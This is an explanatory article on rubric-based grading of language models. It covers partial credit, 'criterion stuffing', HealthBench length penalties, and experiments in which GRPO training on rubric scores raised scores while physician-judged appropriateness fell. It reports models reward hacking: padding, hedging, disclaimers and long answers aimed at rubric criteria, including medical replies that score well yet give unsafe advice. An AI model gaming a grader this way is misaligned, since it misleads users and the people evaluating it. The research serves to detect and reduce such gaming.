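Few teachers would give a student zero for a solution that sets up the physics correctly but drops a minus sign at the end. Partial credit also makes a test more informative. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, four models completed only 1.0 to 3.8 per cent of their runs perfectly. Pass-or-fail marking would barely distinguish them, but their partial scores range from 32.2 to 40.0 per cent and put Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* still caps the score when a code change lacks an essential property, because such a change could otherwise score well by meeting the other criteria.

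Lawyers have a further reason, since a well-argued answer to a disputed question can be good work even if the examiner would decide the case differently. *SoK* therefore recommends giving credit for arguments and never for bare results, with examiners defining in advance which errors they regard as cardinal. The Thai Bar Council's marking scale, which *NitiBench+* (2026) uses to grade models, gives 2 to 4 marks out of 10 for good reasoning that leads to the wrong answer, and 0 or 1 for the right answer with unusable reasoning. Only the right answer with very good reasoning earns 9 or 10. The examiner considers the answer and reasoning together, so a wrong answer can't score above 4 however many sound points accompany it, whereas the reply that sent the man with chest pain to his family doctor scored the equivalent of 8.

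Other scales give more credit to a wrong answer. The human markers in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, give up to 7 points for covering the standard steps and 3 for the final answer. They give no credit for incorrect steps, so a solution with a wrong final answer can score near 7 only if it gets most of those steps right. *PLawBench* (2026), on legal practice, marks the conclusion, the statute, the facts and the reasoning separately, and tells the judge to score each item without considering the others. A reply that cites the right statute and restates the facts therefore keeps the points for both, even if its conclusion follows from neither.

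Financial analysts made a similar distinction when they compared two sets of rubrics without knowing who had written them. They wanted credit for calculation, and less credit for collecting figures. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a system that generates rubrics for financial research, gave 12.4 points to an answer that only looked up the starting revenues, while the expert's rubric gave it nothing. One analyst said the generated rubrics gave too much weight to inputs and intermediate calculations. But on six other questions another analyst preferred the expert's rubric because it scored each step of the calculation, and two analysts objected to a rubric that put 75 points on the final answer.

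One way to tell whether credit is deserved is to correct the mistake and see what the credited work contributes. If a student dropped a minus sign, restoring it makes the rest of the derivation lead to the right answer, so the points reflect progress towards it. If a reply gave a man with chest pain the wrong advice but listed the hospital tests accurately, the list is still accurate once the advice is corrected, but it played no part in the decision and did not bring the reply closer to the right advice.

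How much credit a partly correct answer deserves also depends on the purpose of the score. The same answer can deserve 60 per cent as an exercise and nothing as advice. A teacher who wants to know what a student has learned can reasonably credit a good attempt. A client needs advice that is safe to act on, and Drozdov and colleagues argue that partly correct legal research has no partial value, because one missed exception can reverse the result.

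A total score does not show which kind of credit an answer has earned. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a calculus student who made algebraic errors in a derivative but still gave the correct critical point, $x = 3$. The teaching assistant gave the answer 2 points. An AI grader that scored differentiation, critical points, classification and the maximum independently gave it 5. The paper attributes the difference to the two rubrics, not to a mistake by either grader. Whether the student deserved the points for $x = 3$ depends on how a faulty derivative led to the right value, but a grader that scores the critical point separately can award those points without checking.

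## How long answers collect criteria

When a grader scores each rubric item separately, a writer can do well without seeing the rubric or knowing which items matter, by mentioning everything that might count. Criterion stuffing means adding material to an answer because it may satisfy more criteria, not because the question needs it. Everything in such an answer can be true.

### The arithmetic of naming everything

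Suppose an examination asks which checks a surgical team should make before an operation. Forty checks sound plausible, and the rubric gives one point each for ten of them. If extra items cost nothing, a candidate who names $n$ of the forty at random can expect

$$n \times \frac{10}{40}$$

points. Naming 10 checks earns 2.5 points on average, and naming 30 earns 7.5. A careful candidate who names only seven checks, all of them on the rubric, earns 7 and on average loses to the one who guessed thirty times.

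Language models can guess better than chance which items a rubric will reward. If a model lists the most likely items first, each further item adds less to the expected score than the one before. But if the rubric doesn't penalize extra items, adding another never lowers the expected score, so the scoring creates no incentive to stop.

Now let the examiner deduct $q$ points for each item that is irrelevant or false, and let $f$ be the share of plausible items that earn credit. The expected score becomes

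$$n\,\big(f - (1-f)\,q\big)$$

Random naming stops paying when $q$ reaches $f/(1-f)$. With ten credited items out of forty, that is one third of a point.

| Deduction per wrong item | 10 named at random | 30 named at random | 7 named, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 1/4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 7 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | −5 | −15 | 7 |

Multiple-choice examinations with four options have long used the same deduction of a third of a mark, for the same reason. It removes the gain from blind guessing but not from informed guessing. An item with a 40 per cent chance of being on the rubric still adds 0.2 points on average. With a deduction of $q$ points, an item is worth including when its chance of earning the point is above $q/(1+q)$, so if the deduction is a full point, only items that are more likely right than wrong are worth including.

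Few rubrics can make such deductions, because whoever writes them would have to anticipate the thirty wrong items as well as the ten right ones. More commonly, a rubric has one general criterion, such as deducting 3 points if the answer contains irrelevant checks. This works badly against stuffing because an answer loses the same 3 points for one irrelevant check as for thirty. Naming 10 checks at random would earn −0.5 points on average, naming 30 would earn 4.5, and naming all 40 would earn 7, as much as the careful candidate. Canada's key features cases avoid the problem by giving candidates no credit for their selections if they choose too many.

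An examiner may also want to deduct more for false items than for irrelevant ones, because a false statement about a drug can injure the patient, while an unnecessary but harmless check only wastes the team's time.

### When extra text helps the reader

An answer may be long because the question requires it. Suppose a woman writes that her calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight. She may have a blood clot in a deep vein and needs to be assessed the same day. The table shows four kinds of text that could lengthen a reply to her.

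| Kind of text | Example | Use to the reader | When it earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful completeness | "Call an ambulance if you become breathless, because a clot can travel to the lungs." | Tells her when the danger has increased | When a criterion asks for warning signs |
| Padding | "Veins carry blood back to the heart, and many people now take long flights." | None | When a criterion happens to mention circulation |
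| Hedging across rival conclusions | "You may need a scan today, or you may be able to rest the leg for a week." | Leaves her to make the decision | When a criterion checks only whether the reply mentions a scan |
| Boilerplate | "This is general information. Please consult a health professional." | Almost none, since it would fit any question | When a criterion asks for a disclaimer |

A sentence adds useful completeness if the reader would know less about what to do without it. Without the sentence on breathlessness, the woman might wait at home with a clot in her lungs. The same sentence would be padding in a reply about a sprained wrist, so a list of forbidden phrases can't separate useful sentences from padding. Researchers also add irrelevant padding to good answers to test whether a grader rewards it.

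Headings are a milder form of boilerplate. They help readers navigate a long reply, but a judge that checks for the topic may accept a heading such as "Warning signs" with nothing useful below it. Disclaimers can earn many more points, since they carry nearly a fifth of the weight in HealthBench by Mahmoud and colleagues' count. Some of that weight is deserved, because telling this woman to see a doctor today is the most important advice she could get. But if the criterion doesn't mention urgency, a closing line that recommends professional advice in general can earn the same points.

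Hedging does more harm than padding because it removes the decision the reader asked for. It can also score higher than a definite answer. Suppose a criterion gives 10 points for naming the correct cause of the swelling, and a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to a clot. If it gives only that diagnosis, it earns 7 points on average. If it lists a clot, a torn muscle, a skin infection and a burst cyst without choosing between them, it earns all 10 as long as one of the four is right. If the points were divided by the number of rival conclusions, the list would earn only 2.5, less than the single diagnosis earns on average.

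Applying that rule to every list would be too harsh. Doctors often can't settle a diagnosis from a written message, so a good reply may mention several causes. Unlike a hedge, it also states which cause is likely or dangerous enough to act on and what the patient should do now. For example, a reply could list all four causes and still tell her to get a scan today.

### Deducting points for length

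Corrections for length are older than the current rubric benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0, a 2024 test that compares models' answers with stored GPT-4 Turbo answers, also reports a win rate adjusted for length, because AI judges tend to favour the longer of two answers. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on rubric scores and reported both win rates in *Rubrics on Trial*. The plain win rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose by 19.3 percentage points, but its adjusted rate rose by only 9.5. For a smaller Qwen2.5 model, the gains were 8.5 and 3.9 points. For Qwen3-4B, they were 3.5 and 3.8 points, so its improvement did not depend on length.

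HealthBench Professional applies a correction to the rubric score itself. If $s$ is the score of an answer and $\ell$ is its length in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

An answer of exactly 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its score. For HealthBench Professional, $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$, so every further 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark, $c$ is $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$, or 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. The length excludes any reasoning the model produces before its final answer.

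The next table shows how this affects four models. One, a medical version of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, was trained partly on rubric scores. The medical model's developers ran all four themselves, without a reasoning stage, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
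| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| Medical version of Gemma | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |

On HealthBench Hard, the length adjustment moves the medical model from first place to third and lowers its score by 16.6 points, which implies that its answers averaged about 4,100 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol gains 2.6 points because its answers averaged only about 1,700 characters. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment puts GPT-5.6 Sol in first place instead of Claude Opus 5. So the ranking of leading models can depend on a constant that the benchmark's designers chose.

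The medical model scores 18.9 points higher than the original Gemma on HealthBench Hard and 12.3 points higher on HealthBench Professional. After the length adjustment, it still scores 6.8 and 8.9 points higher. The adjustment formula counts only characters, so the lost points do not prove that the extra text was stuffing.

The penalty is also too small to stop writers from adding sentences aimed at likely criteria. Suppose a criterion is worth 5 of the 55 points available, or 9.1 points out of 100, and a writer can address it in one sentence of 150 characters. In an answer already longer than 2,000 characters, the added sentence loses 0.4 points at the lower penalty rate and 1.2 at the higher. Adding it therefore raises the expected score if its chance of meeting the criterion is above about 5 per cent at the lower rate or 13 per cent at the higher. In the example of the surgical checks,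 even a random item had a 25 per cent chance. The penalty mostly deters long explanations and has little effect on short mentions, which are often all that a presence criterion requires.

The length adjustment also doesn't deter short wrong answers. Because the formula is symmetrical, an answer of fewer than 2,000 characters gains points. If the woman with the swollen calf received only the reply "Rest the leg and it will settle", which meets no criterion, the formula would add about 6 points at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. If the formula were applied literally, a blank reply that triggered no negative criteria would score 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, not far below the adjusted score of Gemma 4 31B. Negative criteria reduce this advantage when they cover the particular mistake, but the length adjustment adds as many points to a dangerous answer as to a correct one of the same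 length.

### Tuning an answer to the adjusted score

Developers who know the scoring formula can tailor answers to it. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system built on Google's Gemini models that uses separate steps to gather evidence, reason about the case, write the answer and check it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco first looked at how the system's scores on HealthBench Professional varied with answer length. Answers below 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. Above 5,000 characters, the length penalty outweighed the points gained from the extra text.

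These averages do not prove that lengthening a short answer would improve it, because some questions may be both hard to answer and likely to produce short replies. But Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that short answers tended to omit the specific facts that earned rubric credit, so they chose a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and had the checking step cut anything beyond 3,000. They instructed the system to remove filler, introductory sentences and headings with only one sentence below them, but never drug names and doses, thresholds, time limits, warning signs or possible diagnoses.

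| | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 |
| Score with GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Score with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.677 | 0.659 |

On a 100-point scale, the shorter answers scored 1.1 points higher with GPT-5.4 as judge and 1.9 points lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a statistical uncertainty of about 2.3 points for a single score, which is larger than either change, so the disagreement between the judges may be partly due to chance.

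Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gain under GPT-5.4 mainly to the smaller length penalty. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by 4.7 points, yet the adjusted score rose by only 1.1. If the GPT-5.4 scores include the adjustment, as their explanation implies, the answers must have lost about 3.6 points on the rubric itself, apart from any effect of clipping scores at zero. Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the cap did not lower rubric scores, because the number of cases scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. But an answer that fell from 0.8 to 0.7 would not change that count.

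The cap removed length as an easy source of points, but it gave the developers two new targets, a particular character count and a high density of facts that earn points. They chose the character count using the same 525 cases on which they reported the final score. The facts they preserved matter to doctors, and a shorter answer that keeps them may well be easier to use. But criteria also tend to mention such specific facts, so the system could raise its adjusted score by fitting them into less space without reasoning any better about the patient.

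Cruz and Rey-Blanco themselves object that the penalty can lower scores for content a clinician needs, such as references, caveats, supporting reasons and contraindications specific to the patient. The objection is strongest for complicated cases, since a patient who takes eight drugs may need a warning about several of them, and each warning is penalized as much as the same number of characters of filler. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest that clinicians should check how quality changes with length, that the penalty perhaps should not be linear, and that references and appendices should not count when they make an answer easier to verify without changing its substance. Counting characters also treats languages unequally, because a Chinese answer needs far fewer characters than an English one with the same content.

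These changes would make the penalty fairer, but someone would still have to decide which text was necessary. If a rubric's author can decide that for a particular question, deducting points for specific irrelevant material is more accurate than deducting them for length. A length penalty is more useful for a benchmark with thousands of questions, where nobody has time to list the likely padding for each one.

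### When the criteria themselves reward style

A length penalty doesn't change the criteria, so any that reward style still reward it. *Rubrics on Trial* gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "Canberra". One rubric has three equally weighted criteria, one for the right answer and two for style. A reply that gives the wrong city in the preferred style meets two of the three and beats a plain reply with the right city.

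Yang and colleagues measured how often style leads to wrong rubric judgments using RM-Bench, a set of paired answers, one better than the other. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version with headings, lists and bold type. The researchers always used the concise version of the better answer but varied the style of the worse one. When the worse answer was longer or had formatting, the better answer generally received the higher rubric score less often. The drop was largest for ordinary conversation and questions about safety. Because the better answer stayed the same, the lost accuracy came from the more elaborate presentation of the worse one.

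Their remedy is to test each proposed criterion before adding it to the rubric. In one part of the test, a language model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits that answer as little as possible to meet it. In a separate step, the same model compares the two versions without seeing the rubric. Suppose the task is to pick the prime number from a list, and a criterion requires the reply to check the options in two steps before choosing. A good reply might check them in one step, by noting that every other option is divisible by 3. Splitting that check into two steps wouldn't improve the reply, so the criterion fails the test and stays out of the rubric.

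In RM-Bench's conversation category, averaged over all combinations of style, rubrics generated in a single attempt picked the better answer in 63.0 per cent of pairs. The full method reached 68.0 per cent, or 63.9 per cent without the test just described. In every subject, the full method was also more accurate than both alternatives when the worse answer was long or formatted. It reduced the effect of style without removing it, and it depends on a model that can tell whether an edit has really improved the answer.

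Training a model on criteria doesn't always make its answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed HealthBench's specific medical criteria into 29 general ones, such as not inventing facts and asking for missing information. For each question, a language model selected the criteria that applied, and the average verdict on those became the training reward. The trained models' answers did not get longer, and in some settings got shorter. The general criteria may have helped, because a model can't satisfy a rule against inventing facts by adding another item to a list.

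Selecting only the relevant criteria also mattered. In a separate test without training, the researchers put the criteria into GPT-5's instructions and graded its answers with the physicians' original rubrics. On tasks involving health data, it scored 0.60 when given only the relevant criteria and 0.49 when given all 29. Trying to satisfy every available criterion can therefore lower even a rubric score, at least when the score comes from a different rubric.

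Stable length is still weak evidence against criterion stuffing. Yang and colleagues warn that a model with shorter answers may have learned to use stock phrases or excessive disclaimers, or may focus on whatever the judge detects most easily. In a training experiment described in the next section, shortening the answers did not restore their quality.

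## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric score

When developers train a model on a rubric score, the model learns to write more of whatever kind of answer the rubric overrates.

### How a few extra points become a habit

The main experiments below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, 16 in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, and an AI judge scores each answer against the rubric. GRPO converts the score $R_i$ of each answer into an advantage,

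$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A small update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The chest pain rubric gives 10 points for telling the man to call an ambulance and 5 for each of nine supporting criteria. Suppose a model writes four answers that all send him to his family doctor next week. Three of them meet three supporting criteria and earn 15 points, and the fourth meets four and earns 20. The advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth, so the fourth becomes more likely although its advice is just as dangerous. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the effect of the size of its lead, so its advantage would still be 1.73 if it had met all nine. The 10-point criterion has no influence because all four answers miss it,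 so a model that never makes the right decision learns only from the other criteria.

A sentence that earns extra points on one prompt may fit thousands of others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that large training sets contain many generic criteria, such as "well-organized". A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can meet that criterion wherever it appears, whatever the summary contains.

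*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias instead of the quality. Researchers can't tell from a rising score which of the two is growing, so they need a measure of quality that wasn't used in training.

### Judges with the rubric and judges without it

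Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three leading models judge answers to 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. The panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, against the untrained model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

For this rubric-free judgement, each panel model rated both answers in every pair from 1 to 7, once in each order. The table gives the average ratings.

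| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three panel models, which come from different companies, rated the trained answers worse overall.

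The instructions for the rubric-free judgement, however, told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most patients would probably agree with that standard, but it alerted the judges in advance to the trained model's typical fault, which may have enlarged the preference. No physicians took part in the comparison.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. On the 718 prompts where judging with and without the rubric each produced a majority winner, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68 per cent, and judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. That could explain the verdicts of judges who used the criteria, but judges who never saw them also objected less.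 A more likely reason is that the trained model's answers to these prompts were shorter, at 3,444 characters on average instead of 5,778.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. These figures come from GPT-5.4 alone. Even in science with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of the rubric-free comparisons.

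### More claims, and more false ones

The criteria that the trained model learned to meet help explain these ratings. The next table shows the percentage of points each model earned in the medical run with the strong judge, broken down by the same categories as the earlier count of criteria.

| Category | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Topic mention | 35.0 | 58.4 |
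| Listing of items | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Specific assertion | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Style and communication | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| **All presence-based** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
| Verified correctness | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Constraint | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

The two most formulaic categories, disclaimers and bare mentions of a topic, rose the most. But specific assertions, most of which are correctness criteria under the definition used here, carry so much weight that they account for nearly half of the total gain. The model learned to state more of the facts that the rubrics rewarded, but it did not get better at leaving out what they penalized.

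During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training and found that the total number of claims and the number of false claims both rose.

They then looked at whether this growth went together with meeting presence criteria. They compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt, because hard questions tend to produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which makes pooled results misleading. The share of presence-based points correlated at 0.44 with the number of claims, 0.20 with the number of false claims, and −0.01 with the proportion of claims that were false. The model made more claims as it met more presence criteria, but individual claims apparently did not become less reliable. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two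 false ones and an answer with 50 contains five, and a patient may act on any of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these findings are correlational. Length, the number of claims and the number of criteria met all rose during training, and they did not train a second model on a rubric with more penalties to test whether that would reduce false claims. They also ran each training setting only once.

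### The fall on physicians' criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes more controlled experiments. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, adding up the points in the usual way, and repeated the training three times. They measured coverage, which is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness, which is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. One of these separate criteria is whether a referral to emergency care is clear.

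After one model was trained on the rubric score, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell by more than half in a larger model with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a second set of runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria. One is that the referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. The other is that the reply must ask for missing information or explain what to do in the likely situations.

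The size of the fall depends a good deal on who grades the answers.

| Judge of appropriateness | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge used in training, so it may share some of the errors the model had learned to exploit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure). All three judges recorded a loss, but none precisely estimates how physicians would have graded the answers.

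### Why medicine suffered most and writing improved

The researchers also trained separate models on science, general dialogue and writing. They compared the models by checking answers to 200 prompts in each field against four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, avoids useless or repeated material, and separates what is established from what is uncertain. In another test, two AI judges chose between answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

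| Field | Untrained score | Change after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Every measure favours the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in writing. In science, the two judges almost completely disagree. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though nearly all the answers it chose failed its own check for useless or repeated material. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. So whether training made the science answers worse depends partly on whether the reader wants a survey or a focused reply.

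Some differences between fields follow from what the rubrics reward. Medical rubrics give points for naming an item without analysing it, as the editing experiment described earlier showed, while science rubrics do not. But rubrics in all four fields reward correct, relevant material that nobody asked for. Adding such material to an untrained model's answer raised the score by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science.

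By that account, writing should have suffered too, but it improved. The researchers don't settle why, though they suggest that a model may work new material into a story or essay instead of appending it. The rubrics also differ in form, with 7.5 criteria per question in science, some of them negative, and 27 to 32 positive ones in the other fields. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

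### Remedies that did not work

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so length was an obvious possible cause of the problem. The researchers halved the length limit during training. In other runs, they added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the untrained model. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. The table also includes the rubric with heavier critical criteria, which, as described earlier, did not help.

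| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed rubric | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Heavier critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty, 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| KL penalty, 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Answers that were 42 per cent shorter were hardly more appropriate. The strongest KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only because training had barely changed the model, whose coverage was within two points of the untrained model's. Weaker penalties lowered coverage without improving appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in all their runs, and it did not prevent the reversal there either.

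*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length is not the cause. But the experiment shows only that cutting very long answers to merely long ones doesn't help, since even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. It didn't test what a model would learn if it had to keep its answers near 3,000 characters.

Two other changes did help. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the reply to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, although this criterion nearly repeats the physicians' criteria. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them, so that each group counts only if the reply meets every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. This is evidence that the content of the criteria is not the only cause, although Mahmoud and colleagues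 mostly blame it. The two explanations are compatible, because a missing penalty and a total in which other points offset errors both reward added text.

### A signal for when to stop

If a model improves at first and deteriorates later, developers could keep an earlier version, but the turning point is hard to notice. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. A panel of leading models could detect the decline but is expensive to consult throughout training.

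Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. For every answer, they calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to it with the rubric in its instructions, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$, and without, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$. The gap is the average difference over all these answers:

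$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

It is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model without the rubric writes more like the model that has it.

On the panel's verdicts, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the medical rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. In the weak-judge run, training never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of what the model learns in training is evidently how to anticipate criteria it could already meet when told about them.

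In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end every time, so it never indicated that training should stop early. But the practical benefit of using the gap was small. In medicine with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's best score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent.

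The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures how closely the model behaves as if it had that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric clearly preferred the untrained model by then.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the deterioration rather than detect it. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from other sets. For the largest medical model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Answers from late in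 training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

A judge that is merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, so constant bias can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers do.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, randomly removes some criteria from each rubric at every training step and calculates the score from the rest, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so that no answer can win simply because its criteria were easier. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judge calls.

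A trick that meets one generic criterion then earns points only at the steps where that criterion remains. Let $d_k$ be the points by which an answer is ahead of its group's average on criterion $k$, and let $f$ be the chance of dropping each criterion. Before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the answer's lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

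Suppose an answer leads by 10 points and $f$ is one half. Its average lead under dropout is 5 points, however the lead is spread across criteria. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the standard deviation is also 5, since the answer either keeps its lead or loses all of it. If the lead comes from ten criteria worth a point each, the standard deviation is only 1.6. Dropout makes the signal noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it is why the method works.

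The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent.

| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

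The science gains are larger and more convincing than the medical ones. Almost every figure comes from a single training run. The only repeated setting was the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped, and its second run averaged 23.1, no better than without dropout, so the largest medical gain may be chance. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria for the 8B medical model lowered its score to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

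Dropping near-duplicate criteria together, which Yang and colleagues call Block Dropout, raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. They tried it because three near-duplicates, each with an even chance of being dropped, all disappear in only one step out of eight, whereas a block disappears in one out of two. However, the 2.8-point gain depends on the same disappointing 4B run. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

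Even where dropout works, it only slows the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science model peaked at 69.8 per cent but averaged 57.4 per cent late in training. Its peak without dropout was 67.5 per cent. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would gain more by keeping the best early version than by dropping criteria and training to the end.

### Evidence that rubric training can help

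In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, both judges' scores rose for the first 240 steps, so the early gains were probably real. *Rubrics as Rewards* also reports that training on rubric scores clearly outperformed training on a judge's single overall rating.

Tests with an answer key are better evidence because an answer can't gain points on them by covering more topics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on summed science rubrics improved from 42.9 to 49.8 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. After medical training, the smaller model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and the larger model's score stayed level.

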